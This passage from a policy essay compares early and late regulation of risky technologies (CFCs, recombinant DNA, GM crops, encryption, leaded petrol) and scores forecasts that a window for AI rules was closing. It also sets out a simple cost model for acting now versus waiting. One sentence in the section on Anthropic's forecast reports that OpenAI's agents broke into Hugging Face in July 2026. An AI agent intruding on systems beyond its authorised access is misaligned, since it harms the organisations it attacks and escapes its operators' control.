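| EU data protection directive, 1995 | Differing national laws | National laws to copy | 5 years after the proposal | Very many | Not needed | In some countries | Replaced by the GDPR |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | No single event | No | 3 years after the proposal | Many | Not needed | In some sectors | Main duties postponed |
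| California SB 53, 2025 | Veto of a stricter bill | Yes | 1 year | Few | Not needed | None | In force |
| US drug law, 1938 | Elixir deaths | Yes, except for safety tests | 8 months | Many | Not needed | FDA | Strengthened in 1962 |
| US drug amendments, 1962 | Thalidomide | Yes | 3 months | Many | Not needed | FDA | In force |
| Federal Aviation Act, 1958 | Mid-air collisions | In outline | 2 years | Few airlines | Not needed | Yes | In force |
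| Toxic Substances Control Act, 1976 | White House report, then scandals | Yes | 5 years | Many | Varied | EPA | Weak, rewritten in 2016 |
| US right-to-know law, 1986 | Bhopal | State laws to copy | 22 months | Many | Not needed | EPA | In force |
| REACH, 2006 | Ministers' request for a review | No | 8 years | Many | Varied | National authorities | In force, with many poor files |

The ban on CFC sprays and the first cuts under the Montreal Protocol pass all four tests. The NIH guidelines pass the first three, but later experiments suggested that most of the restricted work had been fairly safe, so the guidelines may not have prevented much harm. Casualty figures can't settle whether the embryo limit was worthwhile, because it was a response to a moral objection. It is too soon to judge the two AI laws.

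A ready draft is the condition most clearly linked to quick passage. Where one existed, the law usually passed within two years of the triggering event, with the Toxic Substances Control Act as the main exception. These laws look fast partly because the count starts at the trigger and leaves out earlier work on the bill. The 1938 drug bill had already spent more than four years in Congress when Elixir Sulfanilamide went on sale.

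Eight early rules are too few to prove much, and the table includes them because they became law. A useful check is to compare them with early attempts that failed, such as the sixteen recombinant DNA bills of 1977, the FTC's request for a privacy law in 2000 and California's SB 1047.

### Which conditions hold up

The early rules on CFCs and recombinant DNA both dealt with dangers that scientists could check one step at a time, using balloons, laboratory reactions or bacteria fed to volunteers. This gave officials some reason to act before the question was settled, and a way to find out later whether they had overreacted. Strong evidence of harm mattered less than one might expect. The American ban on asbestos collapsed in court despite overwhelming evidence, while the rules on CFC sprays succeeded before anyone had confirmed the theory behind them in the ozone layer itself.

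It helped the Montreal negotiators that they had to persuade only a handful of chemical companies. But the same companies had helped to defeat the EPA's 1980 proposal to limit all CFC production, and governments left social media mostly alone even though a few large firms dominated it. A small industry is easier to bargain with, but it is also better at organising against a rule. The EU's data protection directive succeeded even though it covered almost every business in Europe.

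Most of the early rules had some support from the people they restricted. Airlines wanted licensing, biologists asked for their own guidelines, and embryo researchers preferred a licence to a ban. The CFC makers fought the spray-can ban, but many of the companies that filled the cans had already switched to other propellants. Winning this kind of support can mean accepting weaker rules. SB 53, for example, requires much less of AI companies than the vetoed SB 1047 would have.

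Control over funding worked very well for NIH because few academic biologists could do without its grants. But that control is not enough by itself. The agencies that paid for the internet's research networks did not use their funding to improve security after the Morris worm.

The best predictor of success in the table is a light burden on the people who had to obey. Consumers could buy a pump spray, laboratories waited months rather than years, and the embryo limit prohibited nothing that anyone could yet do. Even the Montreal Protocol fits fairly well, because its first cuts fell mostly on uses that were easy to replace and left a decade for the rest. But a rule that is easy to obey may achieve very little. One that only writes down what companies already do would easily pass the first three tests and fail the fourth.

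The Montreal Protocol and the NIH guidelines were helped by having room for revision, while the Toxic Substances Control Act, which had no scheduled review, stayed weak for forty years. But the embryo limit has lasted because only Parliament can change it. Revision can also weaken a rule for reasons unrelated to evidence. For example, the contents of the American rule on chemical accidents have changed with each new president.

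Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND Corporation study, offers a different explanation of why scientists observed the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA. The researchers were a small community with shared norms, and they were arguing about a narrow technical question. He contrasts this with the editing of human embryos, which makes genetic changes that pass to later generations. Far more money and many more people were involved than in 1974, and they disagreed about ethics as well as safety. Scientists called for a moratorium in 2015, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies born from edited embryos. He had broken his country's regulations and went to prison, but only after the babies were born.

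The British embryo limit does not fit Vermeer's explanation well, because it also settled an ethical dispute and scientists have obeyed it. A likely reason they have obeyed it is that Britain combined a criminal penalty with a licensing body that inspected the laboratories.

### Pesticides, building codes and seat belts

Bommasani and colleagues give three examples of regulation that protected people without crippling an industry. They use these examples as evidence that safety and innovation can coexist, which is a weaker claim than that governments acted early. None of the three was proactive at the start.

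American farmers were using arsenic-based pesticides by the 1870s, and beekeepers soon complained that the sprays were killing their bees. Morone and Woodhouse trace the rules to complaints like these. In 1919 Boston's health department began seizing western apples and pears, some with more than twenty times the residue that other countries accepted. In late 1925 and early 1926 British newspapers published nearly a thousand articles, cartoons and editorials attacking contaminated American fruit, and Britain threatened an embargo. Congress waited until 1947 to require manufacturers to register pesticides and submit safety tests before selling them.

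Registration did not catch every danger. In 1974 the EPA approved leptophos for use on lettuce and tomatoes despite signs that it damaged nerves, and withdrew the approval after workers at a Texas factory fell ill. Even so, Morone and Woodhouse thought that most Americans were safer from pesticides in the 1980s than a generation or two earlier. In 1970, residues of DDT and similar long-lasting chemicals had come uncomfortably close to the official limits, but the expected daily intake of malathion, a newer pesticide, was later less than 1 percent of its limit.

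Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that building codes found their balance "through significant trial and error". California's rules on safer schools, for instance, followed the Long Beach earthquake of 1933. A code is proactive for new buildings, because builders must comply before anyone moves in, but most of its contents come from earlier fires and collapses.

Seat belts are a clear case of a late rule that worked. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and the United States required belts in new cars from 1968, over the car industry's opposition. By then about 50,000 Americans were dying on the roads each year. In the early 1980s only about one in seven people wore a belt, and a 1984 poll found 65 percent of Americans against laws requiring it. States passed such laws anyway, starting with New York that year, and most people now buckle up. The federal road safety agency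 estimates that belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over four decades. The rule could still work this late because drivers replace their cars every decade or two, so it eventually reached nearly every vehicle.

### Five strategies for averting catastrophe

Morone and Woodhouse asked why the United States had suffered no catastrophe from its riskiest civilian technologies. They studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA, the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect. They expected to find that regulators had managed the risks badly, but instead found five sensible strategies. Regulators had seldom planned these strategies as a system or applied them fully.

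| Strategy | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Protect against the worst | Early commercial reactors needed a building that could contain the worst credible accident | Reactors outgrew this guarantee in the mid-1960s |
| Proceed cautiously | A 1958 law, the Delaney Clause, banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals | The ban was so strict that officials rarely applied it |
| Test | In 1985 engineers in Idaho deliberately made a small reactor lose its coolant | Nobody could safely stage a full-scale meltdown |
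| Set priorities | By 1986 a federal committee had considered nearly 4,000 chemicals and recommended more than 100 for testing | Officials had poor data on how many people were exposed |
| Learn from experience | After Three Mile Island, regulators changed operator training and control panels | An earlier warning about a similar fault had been lost among thousands of reports |

The strategies work in sequence. Regulators begin with strict precautions because they do not yet know how bad the danger is. They then test the most worrying possibilities first, watch what happens in practice, and loosen or tighten the precautions as they learn. Regulation of recombinant DNA came closest to following the full sequence. Regulation of nuclear power went wrong at the testing stage, because once regulators had decided to prevent reactor cores from melting, they largely stopped research into what a melting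 core would do.

The sequence works only if the initial precautions are bearable. A laboratory can use a weaker strain of bacteria while it waits for test results, but a country cannot easily stop burning coal while scientists refine their forecasts. Morone and Woodhouse found that no government had gone beyond research on the greenhouse effect. Carbon dioxide in the air was then about 350 parts per million, and it is now above 420.

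### Was it luck?

Morone and Woodhouse acknowledged that the country might simply have been lucky, or that the harm might not have appeared yet. They argued that both were partly true, but that the regulators' strategies also deserved a good share of the credit.

Long chains of human and mechanical error led to the accidents at both Three Mile Island and Bhopal. Three Mile Island had several layers of protection, including a containment building, and people within fifty miles received an average radiation dose from the accident of less than 1 percent of what they receive from natural sources in a year. At Bhopal the cooling unit was switched off, apparently to save money. The equipment for burning off escaping gas was under repair, the spare tank was full, and the pumps for the water spray were too small. The comparison makes it hard to believe that precautions are irrelevant, although it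 is only one pair of accidents involving very different hazards.

The ozone case is stronger evidence that luck mattered. The chemist Paul Crutzen shared the 1995 Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, who had first warned about CFCs. In his prize lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs*, Crutzen (1995) concluded that humanity had been very lucky. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. Manufacturers happened to build their products around chlorine, and regulators had no part in that choice. Crutzen argued that if manufacturers had used bromine instead, there would have been an ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons by the 1970s, probably before scientists knew enough to explain it.

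Morone and Woodhouse were also generous about what counted as avoiding catastrophe. They defined a severe threat as one that could kill thousands of people a year. About 460,000 Americans a year were dying of cancer in the mid-1980s, and Morone and Woodhouse attributed 4 to 10 percent of those deaths, or roughly 18,000 to 46,000 a year, to chemicals and pollution. Many came from asbestos and other workplace hazards, which people don't usually think of as chemical catastrophes, but they easily pass the book's threshold.

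Their choice of cases weakens the argument further. A study of threats that did not end in disaster cannot show how often the same strategies failed, just as a study of disasters that led to laws cannot show how often disasters led to none. Their 1988 book also called international action on ozone "improbable", although governments had signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The book's account of the strategies has held up better than its judgement of which dangers were under control. Careful design was probably the main reason Three Mile Island did not become a disaster, but the good safety record of recombinant DNA may owe more to the technique being less dangerous than its inventors feared.

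### When early rules go wrong

Acting very early is rare, which is one reason to doubt that it is easy to do well. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked at 20 possible cases of people tackling a problem a decade or more in advance. It found no clear examples of foresight, though six cases might qualify on further study. The survey took only 10 to 20 hours and set a high bar, excluding efforts that could draw on wider scientific concern or experience with similar problems. Most of the early rules in the table would also fail that test, because they responded to warnings that many scientists already took seriously.

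The early US controls on encryption did more harm than good. In the 1970s academics invented a method that made strong encryption practical for ordinary businesses. The National Security Agency feared losing the ability to read foreign communications, so the government restricted exports of strong encryption for about two decades. Vermeer finds that the controls probably slowed the technology's spread, but the users who most worried the agency could still get it. US software companies lost sales to foreign rivals.

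The controls also made computers less safe. Designers built a deliberately weak, "export-grade" option into some technical standards, and it remained long after the government lifted most restrictions around 2000. In 2015, security researchers were still finding holes it had left. In 2023, they found weaknesses in a radio standard used by emergency services, and Vermeer links these to the same practice. The rule met the first test, since it came before widespread commercial use, but officials kept it for years after the growth of online commerce had changed the balance of risks.

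Too much caution about one risk can also leave less money for reducing others. Estimates reproduced by Morone and Woodhouse put the cost per life saved, in the dollars of the time, at about $140,000 for highway safety programmes, about $300 million for limits on workplace exposure to benzene, and about $3 billion for devices to remove hydrogen from nuclear reactors. These figures are rough, particularly for accidents that have never happened, but the ranking would stay the same even if any one of them were wrong by a factor of five. The strongest argument against precaution in general is that money spent on a remote danger could usually have saved more people elsewhere.

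### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The European Community adopted two directives on genetically modified organisms in April 1990, one for laboratories and factories and one for field trials and sales. The rules came before any known harm from genetically modified crops, when hardly anyone grew them commercially. They required a risk assessment and official consent before a company could release or sell a modified organism.

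The directives looked strict, but they did not stop sales. FoodNavigator's *EU* (2005) explains that they made it difficult to block an application, and 18 products won approval between October 1991 and October 1998. Governments then stopped approving new products, and in June 1999 they broadly agreed on a moratorium, which lasted until 2004. During the moratorium, the EU passed stricter laws that limited approvals to ten years and required labels and records that let officials trace modified ingredients.

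A common explanation is that Europeans were reacting to a different hazard, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. It appeared in British cattle in 1986, and ministers insisted for years that beef was safe to eat. In March 1996 they admitted that BSE had probably caused a fatal brain disease in people, which went on to kill more than 150. Shipments of modified American soya began arriving that autumn. According to *Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union*, a crisis of legitimacy weakened the authority of unelected EU officials and strengthened campaigners who tied the novelty of modified crops to demands for openness and public participation. Tiberghien and Papic also date the change to the mid-1990s, when a technical subject became politically contested.

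The timing only partly fits. Denmark, Greece and Austria opposed modified crops throughout the 1990s, so their position did not depend on the 1996 announcement. France took the industry's side in 1997 and 1998, after the worst of the BSE news. The moratorium came weeks after another food scandal, in which Belgian farms used animal feed contaminated with dioxin. BSE and the scandals around it more plausibly explain how opposition spread from three countries to most of the EU than how it began.

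The benefits of the European rules are hard to find in health statistics. Large scientific reviews have found no evidence that approved genetically modified foods are more dangerous to eat than conventional ones. Supporters can point to consumers' right to choose, and to weeds in the United States that have become resistant to the herbicide used on modified crops. The rules also had drawbacks. The World Trade Organization ruled in 2006 that the EU had unlawfully delayed approvals, and in 2012 the German company BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina. Europe grows very little modified maize but feeds its livestock large amounts of imported modified soya.

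The directives therefore count as early and broadly obeyed. The later revisions responded more to lost public trust than to new evidence of danger, and nobody has shown that they prevented harm. In December 2025, 35 years after the first directives, EU negotiators reached a provisional deal to exempt many gene-edited crops from most of the rules.

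## Forecasts that a window was closing

Campaigners for an early rule often say that a later one will be impossible. It matters whether they are right, because an early rule can be expensive without preventing any known harm, as happened with Europe's directives on modified crops.

### What makes a forecast checkable

Readers can judge the accuracy of a warning that a window is closing only if they know who made it, which kind of window the forecaster meant, what would close it, and by when. The forecaster's identity matters because a bill's supporters have a reason to emphasize urgency, while its opponents have a reason to play it down.

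Even a forecast that gives a date may be hard to score. If a legislature acts before that date, nobody learns whether the chance would have disappeared. If it does not act, the forecaster may have been right that time was short but wrong that the chance would never return, and finding out can take decades.

The four forecasts below vary a good deal in how precise they were. Two came from people who thought it was safe to wait.

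| Forecast | Kind of window | What would change it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| American unions, 1974: a better health insurance bill will be possible after the elections | Policy | A more Democratic Congress | 1975–76 |
| FTC chairman, 2001: it is too soon for a privacy law | Policy | Better evidence on costs | None |
| Anthropic, 2024: governments should act within eighteen months | Unclear | Rapid gains in AI abilities | End of April 2026 |
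| Semafor, September 2026: the window before the midterms is "essentially shut" | Policy | The recess and the elections | November 3, 2026 |

### Health insurance and privacy

In 1973 Senator Edward Kennedy introduced a bill to cover every American through a single nonprofit insurance scheme. According to *The Outlier*, Bird's biography of President Carter, the bill would have driven private insurers out of the market. The AFL-CIO, the main union federation, strongly supported it. The next year President Nixon proposed making employers provide private insurance, and Kennedy worked out a compromise with Wilbur Mills, who chaired the House tax committee. Most union leaders rejected the compromise because they expected Watergate to produce a much more Democratic Congress that November and preferred to hold out for a better bill.

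The unions were right about the election, in which Democrats gained 49 House seats, but they did not get their bill. Kingdon, who was interviewing health officials when Carter took office in 1977, made national health insurance one of his case studies. Conditions looked promising, with large Democratic majorities and a president who had promised a plan. But the administration worried about inflation and the budget, and reformers could not agree on a proposal. Carter and Kennedy eventually backed rival plans, and Congress passed neither.

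The policy window reopened much later. In August 1991, fewer than 1 percent of Americans in one survey called health care the country's most important problem. That autumn Harris Wofford unexpectedly won a Senate election in Pennsylvania after campaigning for national health insurance, and health care quickly became a leading political issue. President Clinton's plan failed in 1994. The Affordable Care Act passed in 2010, 36 years after the unions turned down the compromise. Its reliance on private insurers and employers makes it closer to Nixon's offer than to Kennedy's bill. The unions had mistakenly assumed that a likely change in Congress made a law likely too.

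The privacy forecast is harder to score because it had no deadline. When Timothy Muris declined to ask for a law in 2001, he implied that Congress could still pass one later. Congress still can, but it hasn't in 25 years, and the spread of state laws has made a deal harder. Peter Swire's view that a bill might well have passed in 2001 does not count as a forecast because he formed it years afterwards.

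### Anthropic's eighteen months

Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, published on October 31, 2024, called on governments to act on AI policy "in the next eighteen months" and warned that the window for proactive prevention was "closing fast". That period ended in April 2026. By then, California's SB 53 was in force, New York's governor had signed the RAISE Act, and the EU's duties on developers of general-purpose models had begun to apply under a law adopted before Anthropic's post. South Korea's general AI law, passed in December 2024, had taken effect in January 2026. The US Congress had acted on sexual deepfakes but not on the safety of advanced models.

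"Action on AI policy" is so loose that almost any of these would count. The post also set a more exact standard. Anthropic wanted simple rules that made companies publish their safety policies and risk evaluations, with some way to check that the statements were true. It also wanted governments to give companies a reason to adopt strong policies, since a company could otherwise publish a weak one.

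The California and New York laws are fairly simple and largely meet the demand for publication. They do much less to verify what companies publish or to penalize weak policies. Illinois added compulsory outside audits, but three months after the deadline. Anthropic had said it would prefer a federal law, but it correctly feared that Congress would be too slow and saw the states as a backstop.

The policy window did not close in April 2026. Governments did more about advanced AI over the next five months than in the year before, including the Illinois law, the June executive order and the export controls. Whether the chance for *proactive* rules had passed depends on the type of danger. The company had warned in 2023 that AI might pose real risks in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical weapons within two to three years. In April 2026 it announced Mythos, which was unusually good at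 exploiting software flaws, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. For cybersecurity, eighteen months was therefore a good estimate of how long governments had before visible harm began, though the harm so far has been far smaller than the disasters the company feared.

Anthropic also predicted that delay could lead to "knee-jerk regulation". The Commerce Department's improvised use of export law in June 2026 fits that description fairly well. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in its proposal, because it wanted governments to require something very like the safety policy it had already adopted, and complying would have cost its rivals more.

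### Congress before the 2026 midterms

Everett and Gold's Semafor forecast of September 16 was clear, and it was correct, since Congress passed no law on AI safety before the elections on November 3. It was also easy to make, because both chambers were back only for a short session before leaving to campaign until mid-November, as Shutt (2026) reported in *Congress returns before midterms, but no action expected on AI*. Some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). By late September the only measure with a plausible chance was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

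Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana told Everett and Gold that passing an AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably also in the lame-duck session between the elections and the new Congress. He made an exception for his own "kill switch" bill, which he hoped to pass by unanimous consent, a procedure that any single senator can block. By early December, neither his bill nor any broader AI safety bill had become law. The lame-duck session ends in early January, so that part of his forecast cannot yet be judged.

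The window that Semafor described may have closed for only a few months. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) describes lawmakers as more willing to regulate AI but unlikely to do it quickly. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the Democrats' victory in the midterms could bring a federal standard.

### How often policy changes

An easy forecast should earn less credit than a difficult one, and judging the difficulty requires knowing how often policy changes anyway. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) has the best figures. The researchers sampled organisations from federal lobbying reports and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last issue they had dealt with. They then followed the resulting 98 issues, from trade with China to hearing tests for infants, for four years. Because the researchers chose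 the issues before knowing how they would end, the study avoids selection on the outcome.

| What happened to the policy | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 issues | 58 issues |
| Modest change | 13 issues | 13 issues |
| Significant change | 17 issues | 27 issues |

Someone who predicted "no change" every time would have been right on 69 percent of the issues after two years. Ten of the 68 issues that had not changed by then changed significantly in the next two years. A proposal that had failed in one Congress therefore had about a one in seven chance of succeeding in the next.

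The president's position made a large difference. Policy changed significantly within two years on only one of the 18 issues where the administration defended the existing policy, but on seven of the 12 where it pushed for change. Press and government attention had almost no relationship with whether policy changed. President Trump opposed new AI rules in September 2026, so a law was unlikely even without the short calendar.

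The study also suggests that defeat is seldom final. Lobbying continued on 87 of the 98 issues after the first two years, and 62 had been active both before and after that period. Most of the 98 were ordinary disputes over money and existing programmes, so the figures are only a rough guide to rules for a new technology. They also come from 1999 to 2002, and the researchers acknowledge that their method probably undercounts disputes that only agencies or courts handled.

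### Windows that open on schedule

A missed window matters less if another is due on a known date. Kingdon thought many windows open in regular cycles, and Howlett (1998), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, tested the idea in Canada. He counted how often members of Parliament mentioned six subjects each month from 1977 to 1992: acid rain, nuclear power, Native affairs, the constitution, drug abuse, and capital punishment. He compared the counts with the timing of elections, budgets, and throne speeches, in which the government sets out its programme for a new session.

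Mentions of all six subjects rose with throne speeches, and mentions of all but drugs rose with budgets. Members also raised the six subjects more often in the months around an election. Newspapers clearly led Parliament on only one subject, capital punishment, which they took up about two months earlier. Some subjects came up in debates about others, as Native affairs did in debate on the constitution. Howlett found no sign of windows that opened at random.

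His evidence for scheduled windows is stronger than his evidence against random ones. He looked for regular cycles in the counts, but a series can have a regular cycle and still jump after an accident. He also measured what politicians talked about rather than what they enacted, and most of the correlations were weak. Still, scheduled events have opened windows for safety laws as well. The expiry of the Superfund tax gave Congress a bill to attach the right-to-know law to, and a ballot deadline forced California to pass its privacy law.

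Reformers can prepare for elections, budgets and the expiry of existing laws. Anyone who warns that everything depends on the current session should therefore explain why reformers could not act at the next of these dates.

### How a window could close for good

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, a chapter from a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, offers one political explanation. He describes regulation as a race between policymakers' learning and the industry's growing political power. Policymakers do not know at first which rules a new technology needs, and they learn mostly by watching people use it. But use also makes the industry grow, and a larger industry has more workers and suppliers who vote, more money to give to campaigns and a message the public knows better. By the time policymakers know the right rule, the industry may be strong enough to block it. Callander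 points to the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

The same power could lock in a technology's design. The first companies to become large can lobby for standards that suit their own approach, which gives newcomers a reason to copy it rather than try something better. Callander suggests giving authority over AI to an independent agency early, before the industry can influence the choice. Another option is to keep the companies with the most money separate from those with the most jobs and public sympathy, so that no group has all these sources of political strength.

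Callander's argument is theoretical, and the lobbying data support it only in part. Baumgartner and colleagues found that the richer side usually faced opponents with similar resources, because a powerful push on one side brings out powerful groups on the other. The two sides were badly mismatched on only 19 of the 98 issues. Defenders of existing policy won six of the seven issues on which they had the large advantage, while challengers with such an advantage got some change on five of twelve. Money therefore seems to help most in blocking a rule, which is what worries Callander. The researchers also suggest that wealthy groups may have won their main advantages before the study began, which fits his account too.

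The AI industry still looks beatable. It failed to get a moratorium on state AI rules through the Senate in 2025, and AI companies have disagreed in public about regulation, the kind of split Callander hopes for.

The other explanation is technical. In *The Closing Window*, a paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain advanced AI if they later decided they had to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of dangerous AI. His plan would ban training runs above a set amount of computing, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and let countries inspect one another. The plan depends on training being hard to hide. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run once it exists.

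He lists fifteen developments that would make the plan harder to carry out, and rates how easily governments could undo each one:

| Could governments undo it? | Examples |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training methods, the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Difficult | Chips spreading to places nobody tracks, society coming to depend on AI |
| Reversible | AI companies' political influence, countries refusing inspections |

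More efficient training is the easiest to quantify. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the slowest of those rates, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ in four years. A limit fixed at 10²⁶ would no longer apply to it, and it might be trained on chips that nobody was monitoring.

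Callander's main reason for thinking that a window can close for good is company influence, which Barnett rates as reversible. Barnett's rating seems closer to the historical record, because powerful industries have often lost eventually. But a reversal that takes 20 years may come too late to stop one of the developments that Barnett considers permanent.

Barnett argues that governments should act early because there may be no reliable sign before a point of no return. He gives no date for that point, so his paper cannot be scored as a forecast, and the same argument would support urgent action in any year. It is more persuasive for the modest steps he recommends now, such as tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them, than it would be for an immediate halt, because those steps would be useful even if the point of no return were far away.

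### Late controls on entrenched products

Collingridge expected a technology to be hard to control once people depended on it. Leaded petrol is a good test of this. American companies began selling it in 1923 to stop engines knocking, and workers making the additive died of lead poisoning the following year. A federal committee found no good grounds for a ban. In the early 1970s, when nearly all American petrol contained lead, the EPA ordered oil companies to start reducing the lead. From 1975 most new cars had catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so carmakers also needed unleaded petrol. Lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. Congress banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

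Removing lead from petrol was therefore still technically feasible after fifty years of dependence on it. Drivers burn a tank of petrol within weeks and, as with seat belts, new cars gradually replace old ones, so a change at the refinery soon reaches nearly everyone. The delay still did serious harm, since two generations of children breathed the lead, and some of it remains in the soil beside busy roads.

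Sulfur in petrol, one of the 98 lobbying issues, is a newer example. At the end of the Clinton administration, the EPA cut the permitted amount by 90 percent. Refiners had to install expensive equipment, and people expected many small refineries in the West to go bankrupt. The refiners lobbied hard against the rule, with help from western governors, but lost. Baumgartner and colleagues attribute this to strong scientific evidence and an alliance between environmentalists and carmakers. An established industry can lose if another powerful industry wants the rule. The Bush administration kept the rule and extended it to diesel.

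The history of asbestos supports Collingridge more. Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999, which stopped new use but left the material in a very large number of existing buildings. The country's safety regulator still attributes around 5,000 deaths a year to past exposure.

These cases suggest that whether a product's technical window has closed depends less on how long the product has been in use than on how long each unit lasts and whether anyone can reach it to change it. By that standard, AI is easy to control while a model stays on its developer's computers, as Anthropic's withdrawal of two models showed. A downloaded copy never wears out, and Barnett notes that governments have no reliable way to verify that every copy is gone. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that the Collingridge dilemma had been a major concern for AI in 2023 and 2024. The dilemma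 may be easier to escape than he feared for models that companies keep on their own servers.

### What waiting costs

Whether to act early depends on how likely the window is to close and on what would follow if it did. Suppose a rule costs 10 units and would fully prevent any harm from a technology. The technology has a 0.2 chance of being harmful, in which case it would do 80 units of harm if left unregulated. Waiting a year would reveal whether it is harmful, but would add 1 unit of expected harm.

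Acting now costs 10 whatever the truth turns out to be. Never acting costs 16 on average (0.2 × 80), so the rule is better than never acting. But waiting might be even better, because there is a 0.8 chance that the government would learn it did not need the rule.

The danger is that the window closes during the year. Call the probability of that *q*. If the technology proves harmful, the government pays 10 for a late rule when the window is still open, and suffers the full 80 when it has closed:

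Cost of waiting = 1 + 0.2 × [(1 − *q*) × 10 + *q* × 80] = 3 + 14*q*

Acting now costs 10. Waiting costs 3 if the window stays open and 17 if it closes. The expected costs are equal when *q*, the probability that the window closes within the year, is 0.5, so the government should act now only if it thinks the window is more likely than not to close in that time.

Other assumptions move that threshold a long way:

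| What changes | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting | Act now if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 3 + 14*q* | 0.5 |
| The harm is 800 instead of 80 | 10 | 3 + 158*q* | About 0.04 |
| A late rule costs 30 instead of 10 | 10 | 7 + 10*q* | 0.3 |
| If the technology proves harmless, repealing an early rule recovers 6 of its 10 | 5.2 | 3 + 14*q* | About 0.16 |

With a harm of 800, even a 5 percent chance that the window will close justifies acting now. So people who fear a catastrophe from AI and people who expect ordinary harms can agree about the politics but disagree about urgency. The example also keeps the loss from the year of waiting at 1. If that loss grew tenfold along with the harm, the total loss from waiting would be at least 12, and acting now would always be better.

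The third row is probably closer to most real cases than the first, because lock-in usually makes a rule harder to adopt but not impossible. The last row describes rules like the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA, which officials relaxed as test results came in. Being able to repeal a rule makes it less risky to adopt one early, but only if the government does repeal it when it should. The export controls on encryption lasted for years after the reasons for them had weakened.

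*q* is hard to estimate, and the base rates help less than they seem to. Policy did not change on most of the 98 lobbying issues, but a government that has just learned that a product is deadly has a better chance of changing policy than a typical lobbyist does. Even so, proof of harm did not bring a quick ban on asbestos. The estimate also has to be about the right window. If the next Congress could easily pass the same bill, the end of this session adds little to *q*. The release of a dangerous model that anyone can download could push it close to 1.

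Assuming that a year's wait reveals the truth favors waiting. If the year taught the government nothing, it would face the same choice again, with less chance of being able to act. Waiting would then cost 11 + 6*q*, which is always more than 10. Callander cites research by the economists Acemoglu and Lensman that supports holding a technology back while researchers can learn about its dangers in the laboratory. But he thinks most lessons about AI will come only from letting people use it, and the industry's growth during that time would raise *q*.
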